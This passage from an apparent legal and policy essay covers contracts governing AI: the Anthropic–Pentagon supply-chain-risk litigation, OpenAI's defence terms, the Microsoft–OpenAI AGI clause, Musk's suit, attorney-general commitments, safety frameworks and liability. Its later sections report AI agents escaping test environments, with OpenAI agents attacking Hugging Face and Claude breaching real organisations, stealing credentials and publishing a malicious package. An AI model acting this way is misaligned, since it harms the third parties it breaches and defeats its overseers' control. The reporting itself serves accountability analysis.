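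In the government's defense, a country can depend on a supplier that it distrusts, and the dependence makes the distrust more worrying. That might explain why Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, but not why the government would look for new ways to use the company's models after deciding that they were dangerous.

### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement statutes. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to sue both there and in California, and it filed both suits on March 9.

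| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by 2 to 1 |
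| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Could notice come afterwards? | No, because the government had shown no urgency | Yes, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |

Much of the difference comes from the wording. Judge Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert attacks, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a product. A company that openly insists on a contract term is not acting covertly, and she saw no reason to suspect that Anthropic would commit sabotage. If stubborn bargaining made a vendor an adversary, the statute would hardly limit the secretary.

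In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The 2018 Act covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and each refusal denies the user a function. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

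The government's lawyers made a similar distinction before the ruling, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports. They argued that the two designations were separate actions under different laws, so Anthropic's win in California did not settle the other case.

Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the government had taken serious action against the company, but they disagreed about what caused that action. The wording of the procurement statutes cannot explain this disagreement, because the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its public statements, whichever statute it uses.

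Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, then required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive. She relied on Michael's memorandum, which said that the risk rose as Anthropic dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The same usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and did not call it a risk.

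The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The majority wrote that "The nub of this dispute was contractual", and relied mainly on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it the $200 million agreement. After Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of military AI in January 2026, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

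The majority's timeline is persuasive about what triggered the break, but less so about why the Pentagon went beyond ending the relationship. In California, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the danger, signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed it. The best reply is that Anthropic's refusal to sign gave the Pentagon a reason to doubt how the company would behave later, but then the case rests on a prediction about the company's character. The courts also reviewed different government actions. Lin considered the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, both of which look more like punishment than the exclusion from Pentagon systems does.

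### The dissent and the appeals

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit because she thought the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion. Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that she placed Anthropic within the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, but this is wrong, probably because of a missing "not".

Henderson read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". The position of this general word at the end of a list of hostile acts suggests that it also means a hostile act. She concluded that the Act did not reach a vendor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

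The majority has a decent textual answer. Congress attached "maliciously" to one item on the list and not to "manipulate", and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where the older statute used "an adversary". But the majority's reading is so broad that nearly every AI company could count as a risk whenever the secretary decides to treat it as one, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government conceded in California that this description fits Anthropic's competitors equally well.

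On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels on such questions.

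The government had also appealed an injunction that Lin issued in March. When she ruled in August, that appeal was on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit decided the case before it.

Until a court changes the September result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. An outright win for Anthropic would not restore the two bans, because neither lawsuit asks a court to enforce them. Lin's March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to another AI supplier. The lawsuits concern how severely the government may treat a company that insists on a contractual limit.

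The dispute affects how hard the next company will bargain. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to give the secretary what he asks for or be labelled a security threat too. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. A vendor that refuses a term may now risk much of its other business as well as the contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about making such disputes public.

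Some people who think vendors should not make rules for the military have still supported Anthropic. Rozenshtein, the law professor who wants Congress to set those rules, filed a brief supporting the company in the D.C. Circuit. So did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. A person can consistently believe that a company should not make military policy and that the government should not blacklist it for declining a sale.

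### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement mostly refers to existing law and relies on technical safeguards to prevent misuse. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in the deal as "safety theater", according to a news report in the California court's record. He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, so the wording of the deal is a better guide to its strength than his remark.

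In March, OpenAI's chief executive announced a contract term stating that, "consistent with applicable laws", the Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Both qualifications could make a large difference.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" has at least two possible meanings. It could require the Pentagon to obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or it could ban only surveillance that is already illegal. Under the second reading, an agency whose lawyers approve the purchase of 50 million phone records could analyse them with OpenAI's system. The clause would then add little to the statutes except a possible claim for breach of contract.

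A contractual limit that refers to applicable law can also change with that law. If Congress weakens a surveillance statute, or a court interprets it more narrowly, the contractual protection may shrink. The parties could avoid this by naming the laws and specifying that they apply as worded on a particular date, although the government would be reluctant to accept one set of rules for OpenAI's system and another for everything else.

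The word "intentionally" leaves unclear whose purpose counts. Suppose analysts use the system to search a foreign suspect's communications, and the results include messages from 10,000 Americans. The analysts did not set out to monitor those Americans, so the agency could say it had kept its promise. If analysts later search the same messages for an American's name, that looks intentional, but the agency might argue that the collection was lawful and that searching material it already holds is not surveillance.

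Amodei had warned that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A ban limited to intentional surveillance does not cover that danger.

The word has a legitimate purpose. Without it, a single American's name in a foreign intelligence file might put the Pentagon in breach, and no intelligence agency could work under such a rule. More precise drafting could deal with both problems. For example, the clause could permit accidental collection but require the agency to delete the material. It could also forbid searches for Americans without a court order and ban the analysis of bulk data about Americans even if the law allows it. Terms like these would be harder to negotiate because they would restrict things the government might want to do.

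The technical safeguards may be more valuable than the contract's wording, as the procurement scholar Tillipman suggests about vendors' controls in general. But a request to summarise a spreadsheet may not reveal who is in it or why someone wants the summary.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another problem for this approach because the majority treated restrictions that a vendor builds into a model as a way of manipulating the product. A filter that blocks a lawful military task seems to fit that description better than a sentence in a usage policy does, so the limits that protect people best also expose a vendor most under the 2018 Act. The Pentagon presumably has no complaint about safeguards it has accepted, but if it changes its mind, the ruling puts it in a strong position to demand their removal.

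### A clause for civilian agencies

Hegseth's directive applies only to the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the civilian government, proposed a standard contract clause on AI that would also give agencies the right to use a system for any lawful government purpose. It is unclear whether the GSA has adopted the clause.

The clause would matter more to most Americans than the military directive, because civilian agencies handle taxes, benefits and immigration. A vendor that wanted to forbid its model's use in automated asylum decisions, for example, would have to drop that condition or stop selling through contracts containing the clause. A large company might be able to refuse one agency, but refusing a uniform clause would mean refusing many agencies at once.

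Standard terms do have advantages. Agencies would have the same rights to every system they buy, and officials would not have to compare a dozen usage policies before starting a project. Uniformity would also make it easier for the government to add protections, since a limit on surveillance in a standard clause would bind every agency that used it. Without such limits, a standard "any lawful use" clause only makes it easier to remove restrictions.

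### Why remedies come late

If the Pentagon had kept both bans in Anthropic's terms and then broken one, Anthropic would first have had to find out. It could not see the prompts, and many uses would have been classified. Asking questions could also hurt the company. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about an operation, Michael cited the question as evidence that the company was a risk.

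Even if Anthropic learned of a breach, the ordinary procedure would be slow. A federal contractor usually submits a claim to the government official in charge of the contract. If that official rejects it, the contractor can go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, which normally award money rather than order an agency to change what it is doing. Meanwhile, the contractor generally has to keep performing the contract. A subcontractor normally cannot bring such a claim itself and has to persuade the main contractor to bring it, which is unattractive for a company that wants more work from the same customer. Some technology agreements have their own dispute procedures, but these would not make a breach easier to detect.

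Monetary damages would also be a poor remedy, because Anthropic might lose nothing measurable if the military misused Claude. Anthropic could stop future deliveries by ending the agreement, but it could not switch off a model already running on military systems.

Anthropic got its quickest relief from public law. It sued in California on March 9 under the Constitution and the statute that governs federal agencies' decisions, and Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, even though Anthropic had no means of recovering its losses if it later won, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges decided that the harm of interfering with military purchasing during a war outweighed a "relatively contained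 risk of financial harm to a single private company."

A court would probably weigh the same interests if a vendor asked it to stop a military use of AI that broke the vendor's contract. The vendor would be asking for much more than Anthropic did, since a judge would have to intervene in an operation instead of a purchasing decision. By the time a court was willing to rule, the operation would almost certainly be over.

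## Contracts that bind the companies developing frontier AI

Acceptable use policies and government contracts restrict what customers do with a model, but rarely how its developer trains it, tests it or decides to release it. A few private arrangements do restrict the developer. Their strength depends on who can enforce them, what triggers them and whether the parties can rewrite them without anyone else's consent. Companies have already rewritten or abandoned several of these arrangements.

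### The conditions on DeepMind's sale

Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014. According to press reports, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology and not to use that technology for military purposes. Neither company published the agreement, so outsiders do not know exactly what would have breached it or whether a court could have enforced it.

Even well-drafted conditions would have been hard to enforce. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind, and a subsidiary cannot realistically sue its parent. The founders might have had a claim as sellers, but they now worked for Google.

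Google never disclosed who sat on the ethics board. In 2018 it took over DeepMind's health unit, whose Streams app gave British nurses and doctors access to patient data. MIT Technology Review wrote that the takeover seemed to weaken DeepMind's repeated promise never to share data with its parent company. DeepMind also spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google had an understandable reason to refuse, since it was funding a company that had lost £477 million in 2019.

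The fate of the military condition is less clear. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published AI principles, in a post co-signed by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. That pledge dated from 2018 and was separate from the terms of the sale, so dropping it did not necessarily breach them. The people best placed to sue over the 2014 condition run part of Google, and nobody appears to have done so.

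### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had a more precise trigger, at least on paper. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and received commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights would end if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and the clause would have kept OpenAI's most powerful technology from an investor.

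OpenAI and Microsoft needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how their test changed. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the original contract became public only as a trial exhibit.

| Date | Test for AGI | Consequence for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" | Its rights end |
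| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Its rights end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | It loses exclusivity and its share of revenue, but keeps rights to models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | None needed for the licence or the payments | Non-exclusive licence through 2032, and a capped share of revenue through 2030 |

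The 2019 definition was open to dispute because honest experts could disagree about what "most economically valuable work" includes, and OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. The $100 billion test was easier to apply, but it measured earning power, so a very popular chatbot might have passed it without outperforming humans at most jobs. The expert panel was probably the best of the three tests, because neither company could decide alone whether AGI had been reached.

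The process OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on for deciding whether AGI had been reached lasted six months. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that this process and the definition of AGI were unchanged. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reports that the clause is gone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions to the terms since the start of 2025.

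Only the two companies could enforce the clause, and they could remove it without anyone else's consent. Even if the clause was meant to benefit the public, the public had no veto, because parties can usually amend a contract before an outside beneficiary has relied on it. The timing was also convenient for the companies, because by September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was predicting that the company would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. His view would not have satisfied the panel, but it might have obliged the companies to convene one.

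The October 2025 revision also contained an unusual limit on model size. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to computing thresholds well above the scale of the leading models of the time (OpenAI, 2025). The limit applied only to Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology, so it probably did more to protect OpenAI's lead than to protect the public. OpenAI's April announcement left it unclear whether the limit still applies.

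### Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, tried to enforce a broader promise. He sued Altman, co-founder Greg Brockman and the company, accusing them of turning a charity devoted to safe AI into a for-profit business worth $800 billion, according to the Daily Journal. His main claims at trial were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose.

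Musk admitted under questioning that he had no contract setting the terms of his gift to OpenAI. He said he had relied on its founding mission and corporate charter, telling the court, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI*, 2026).

After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors in Oakland took about two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI on May 18, 2026. They found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, leaving an antitrust question unresolved (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*; SFist, 2026). Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

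OpenAI won the case, but no court decided whether it had broken its promises. A written gift agreement could have helped Musk a good deal. It could have required OpenAI to get his consent before changing its structure, or to return the money. If OpenAI had then refused, it would have clearly breached the agreement on a known date. Musk could have afforded a lawyer to draft one, but most donors have far less influence over what a charity signs.

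### Commitments to two attorneys general

State officials were in a better position than Musk. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and in OpenAI's case those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held there. OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and doing so was much safer if neither official objected.

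OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It then made about 20 commitments in exchange for their not objecting. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

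The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, contains the most detailed version. On safety and security, directors of the new company must consider only the mission and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Some of these commitments have had visible results:

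| Commitment | What is known |
|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The rule is in the company's charter, but little is public about how directors apply it |
| The safety committee can halt a release | Its chair testified that it had formally requested a delay twice |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year | The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined on September 9, 2026 |
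| The company publishes a progress report every year | It had not published one by September 2026 |
| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control | No such change is known |

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that it had also delayed other releases by asking for more data, and that it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence so far that a private arrangement has made a leading developer wait. It does not show that the 2025 agreement caused the delays, because the committee already had the power to delay releases and Kolter's public account does not date the delays.

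Christiano's appointment shows how a company can keep a promise without changing much. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in October, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but notes that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. California's text requires one "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone on the board in October 2025, a newcomer would not satisfy it, but nobody seems to have pursued the question. Delaware's version requires two directors, including Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

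The memorandum is much harder to rewrite than the AGI clause, because it ends only if both OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing. Disputes go to a state court in San Francisco. The weaker point is the nonprofit's control of the company, which lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares that its board may give up. The attorney general would normally get 21 days' notice of a change of control and could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop the change. The memorandum also specifies no penalty for breach and gives members of the public no stated right to enforce it.

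### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Not For Private Gain (2026) treats the attack as the hardest test of the commitments so far. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious agent behaviour to the test but advised that there was no need to halt it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

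Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. The suspicion is fair but would be difficult to prove. The duty concerns the reasons for a decision, and directors who considered only the mission could still have made a bad one. Employees may also have decided to continue the tests without asking any director. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

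California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta had already had a signed safety agreement with OpenAI for more than a year, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance, not a breach of that agreement.

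The statutes are probably better suited to the case. They let Bonta argue that OpenAI misled and endangered the public, without proving what its directors were thinking, and he can ask for civil penalties. The agreement also seems to have been a poor source of information. It requires OpenAI's senior managers to be available to meet his office every quarter and to provide "timely information about its operations". Duball nevertheless reported on October 2, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that Bonta had served a subpoena. The complaint alleges that OpenAI mostly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

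OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### Safety frameworks that a company can change alone

Developers make most of their safety promises outside contracts. The leading companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. A framework is not an agreement with another party, so the company can revise it whenever it likes.

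Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones continued. That argument has some force, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when the promise helped its reputation and a pause seemed further off. Anthropic did not need approval from any customer, investor or official to make the change.

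A contract could deal with Anthropic's objection by making each developer's pause conditional on the others pausing too. But competitors that agree to limit what they produce may violate antitrust law, so they would need legal advice and perhaps government approval.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, provides for outside testing and for stopping further development when a model reaches "critical" ability in certain fields. In May 2026 it published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Those rules expose OpenAI to penalties if it breaks this second framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the narrower document lacks the commitment to stop and provides only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. OpenAI therefore faces less risk of penalties for breaking its stricter commitments.

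The voluntary framework has still had some effect. OpenAI paused some training and testing as its model Astra approached critical ability in cyber operations. The framework was supposed to specify safeguards for such a model before one existed, but OpenAI had not written them when it gave Astra that rating. It promised an update in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

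A published promise can also become evidence against the company that made it. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models under strict control. This risk gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vaguer ones.

### Testing agreements with governments

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies. The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is called the AI Security Institute.

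Unlike a framework, these agreements provide a tester who does not work for the developer. An outside team may find weaknesses that the company's own staff missed or had grown used to. But the US institute described its agreements as a basis for access and joint research, and did not claim any power to delay a release. If it finds that a model can help someone attack a power grid, it can warn the company and other parts of the government, but the company decides what to do.

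A developer that withdrew from testing would lose some goodwill and perhaps government business, but it probably wouldn't lose a lawsuit. The institutes also need the companies' cooperation, so an institute that is too critical risks getting less time with the next model. A stronger agreement could require the developer to wait a fixed number of days after receiving the results before releasing the model, or to publish its reasons for releasing it. Neither term would require the institute to approve models.

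### A promise to share extreme profits

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large, measured as a share of the world's economic output. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and the company has promised 20% of any annual profit above 1% of that figure, or $1.2 trillion. It would owe $160 billion on a profit of $2 trillion, which is 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, and nothing on a profit of $100 billion.

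The clause is appealing because companies can sign it before anyone knows which of them will succeed. Each promises a share of profits it will probably never earn, so signing costs little now. The public would receive some of the gains from advanced AI even if tax law failed to keep up.

The main objection is that the promise is hardest to enforce when it is most valuable. A company with profits of $2 trillion could hire any lawyer it wanted, move its profits to an affiliate that never signed, or press for new terms. It might also have more influence over governments than the charity trying to collect.

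OpenAI's history gives this objection some support. The company used to cap its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. This arrangement was the closest real example of a windfall clause. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter of the company, worth almost $200 billion by September 2026.

As a simplified example, suppose the cap had limited all investors together to $100 billion. If OpenAI eventually distributed $120 billion, the nonprofit would have received $20 billion under the cap and would now receive $30 billion. If OpenAI distributed $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $900 billion and would now receive $250 billion. The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI has ordinary success, but much worse in the extreme case the cap was meant for. It also makes it easier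 for the nonprofit to spend money early, as Not For Private Gain acknowledges.

A windfall clause would therefore need an independent trustee with the right to sue and to veto amendments, much as California's memorandum cannot be ended without the state's consent. No leading developer appears to have signed such a clause.

### Insurance with safety conditions

An insurer has a financial reason to care how a developer behaves. It can inspect the company's safeguards before selling a policy, charge more if they are poor, and refuse to pay if the company breaks a condition of the cover. For example, a policy could require a developer to isolate its test systems from the internet. The insurer would enforce that condition, and the developer could not drop it before the policy came up for renewal without the insurer's agreement.

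Some insurers have begun to work this way. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. This may be useful for a business whose chatbot might promise a customer the wrong refund, because such losses happen often enough for an insurer to estimate their cost and are small enough for it to pay.

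Large insurers have been more cautious about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. A month earlier the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to about $300 million for new AI risks, though some of its sources disputed the figure. Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books that year for $1.5 billion.

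The gap matters because an insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and better safeguards would reduce that to 0.2%. The safeguards would prevent an average of $80 million in damage a year. But if the policy pays no more than $300 million, the safeguards save the insurer only $2.4 million a year, so it has little reason to offer a larger discount. If the safeguards cost $20 million, the discount alone would not persuade the developer to buy them.

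This is the main objection to relying on insurance for frontier AI, and it is strongest for the worst accidents, which no insurer could cover in full. A developer can also go without insurance unless a customer, a lender or a statute requires it.

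## People who are harmed but signed nothing

Insurers, like the parties to any other contract, have no financial reason to prevent losses they will never have to pay for. Economists call the harm a deal does to outsiders an externality. Ben-Shahar, Hoffman and Hwang (2022) describe contract law as having one overarching goal, to advance the legitimate interests of the contracting parties, with only a few recognised exceptions for agreements that harm others. People whose voices have been cloned, performers outside the union's agreements and companies that AI models have hacked must therefore rely mostly on other kinds of law.

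### A profitable deal that leaves society worse off

In an example with invented numbers, a provider sells a voice-cloning system to the owner of an app that lets anyone upload a recording and get back a copy of the voice. Neither the provider nor the owner checks whether the person in the recording agreed. The system costs the provider $4,000 to supply. The owner pays $10,000 for it and earns $20,000 from it, so the provider gains $6,000 and the owner $10,000, or $16,000 in total. But fraudsters also use the app to phone people in the voices of their relatives, and on average they cheat ten people out of $3,000 each.

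Both companies have kept every promise they made to each other, and the deal makes both better off. But it costs strangers $30,000, so society loses a net $14,000, without counting the fraudsters' takings as a benefit.

Now suppose that identity checks would cost the provider $5,000 and prevent nine frauds out of ten.

| | Companies' combined gain | Strangers' uncompensated loss | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
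| No checks, provider not liable | $16,000 | $30,000 | –$14,000 |
| Checks, provider not liable | $11,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 |
| No checks, provider liable | –$14,000 | $0 | –$14,000 |
| Checks, provider liable | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |

Without liability, the companies earn more by skipping the checks. If the provider has to compensate the victims, the deal loses money without checks but stays profitable with them. The provider would need to charge more than $10,000, but at $16,000 each company would still gain $4,000. If no effective checks existed, the companies would drop the deal, which would also be better for society.

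Liability only has this effect if victims can use it. If one victim in ten manages to trace the voice to the provider and win in court, the checks save the provider just $2,700 in compensation, so skipping them becomes cheaper again. A company also can't pay more than it has, and some harms might exceed anyone's ability to pay. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing for investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

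In principle, the strangers could pay for the checks themselves, since the checks cost $5,000 and would save them $27,000. But nobody knows in advance who the ten victims will be. If the fraudsters might call any of 10,000 people, the checks are worth $2.70 to each person. The time it would take someone to find out that the app exists is worth more than that, and anyone who did find out would be better off letting the other 9,999 pay.

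### People whose voices someone copies

When a scammer clones someone's voice to trick a relative into sending money, the relative can sue him for fraud, if anyone can find him. The person whose voice he copied may have no financial loss to claim, and the right of publicity fits her case poorly because a private phone call is not an advertisement or a product. She would have a stronger claim if a company had sold her voice openly. When two voice actors sued Lovo, the judge noted that New York's statute could make Lovo's subscribers liable too, although they had promised the actors nothing.

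The provider is easier to find than the caller and probably has more money. But a victim who sues the provider for negligence has to show that it owed her a duty of care, and American courts are often reluctant to hold a business responsible for its customers' crimes. A specific warning can strengthen the case. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman suing as Doe says she reported a ChatGPT user to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested the man, who faced four felony counts over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

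Doe is suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, and not for breach of contract. Her case does not involve a cloned voice, and its facts are still only allegations. But someone who had told a provider which account was impersonating her could make a similar argument. The ten victims in the example would probably learn of the app only after losing their money, too late to have warned the provider.

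### Performers outside the union's terms

SAG-AFTRA's replica terms require specific consent and set a minimum payment, but they don't cover a performer whose producer never signed with the union, or the 86th extra on a film whose union terms cover 85. Such a performer also cannot take a dispute to the union's arbitrator. She still has a right of publicity, but she may have signed it away in a broad release on the morning of the shoot, unless one of the newer state laws on replicas limits what she could sign.

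The studios' promise about hiring covered extras does not help her either. Once a studio has hired its 85, it can fill the rest of a stadium with scans of other people without breaking that promise.

The agreement could even make her position slightly worse. When a replica of a covered extra plays a principal role, the studio owes at least the principal performer's minimum for each day of work the replica saves. A replica of an uncovered extra costs whatever she will accept, so a producer who wants cheap replicas has some reason to scan her instead. The agreement could also help her, because a production that has already drawn up a careful consent form for 85 extras may find it simpler to give everyone the same one. Both effects are guesses based on the incentives, and either would depend on producers' habits as much as on the contract.

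### Companies that AI models entered

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests, in which Claude has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had instead entered the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

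In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude extracted passwords and other credentials from the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Claude published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised its explanation of the intrusions. It had first described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but now concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their targets were real. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Google later reported a similar incident (ABC News, *Autonomous AI hacks raise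 thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

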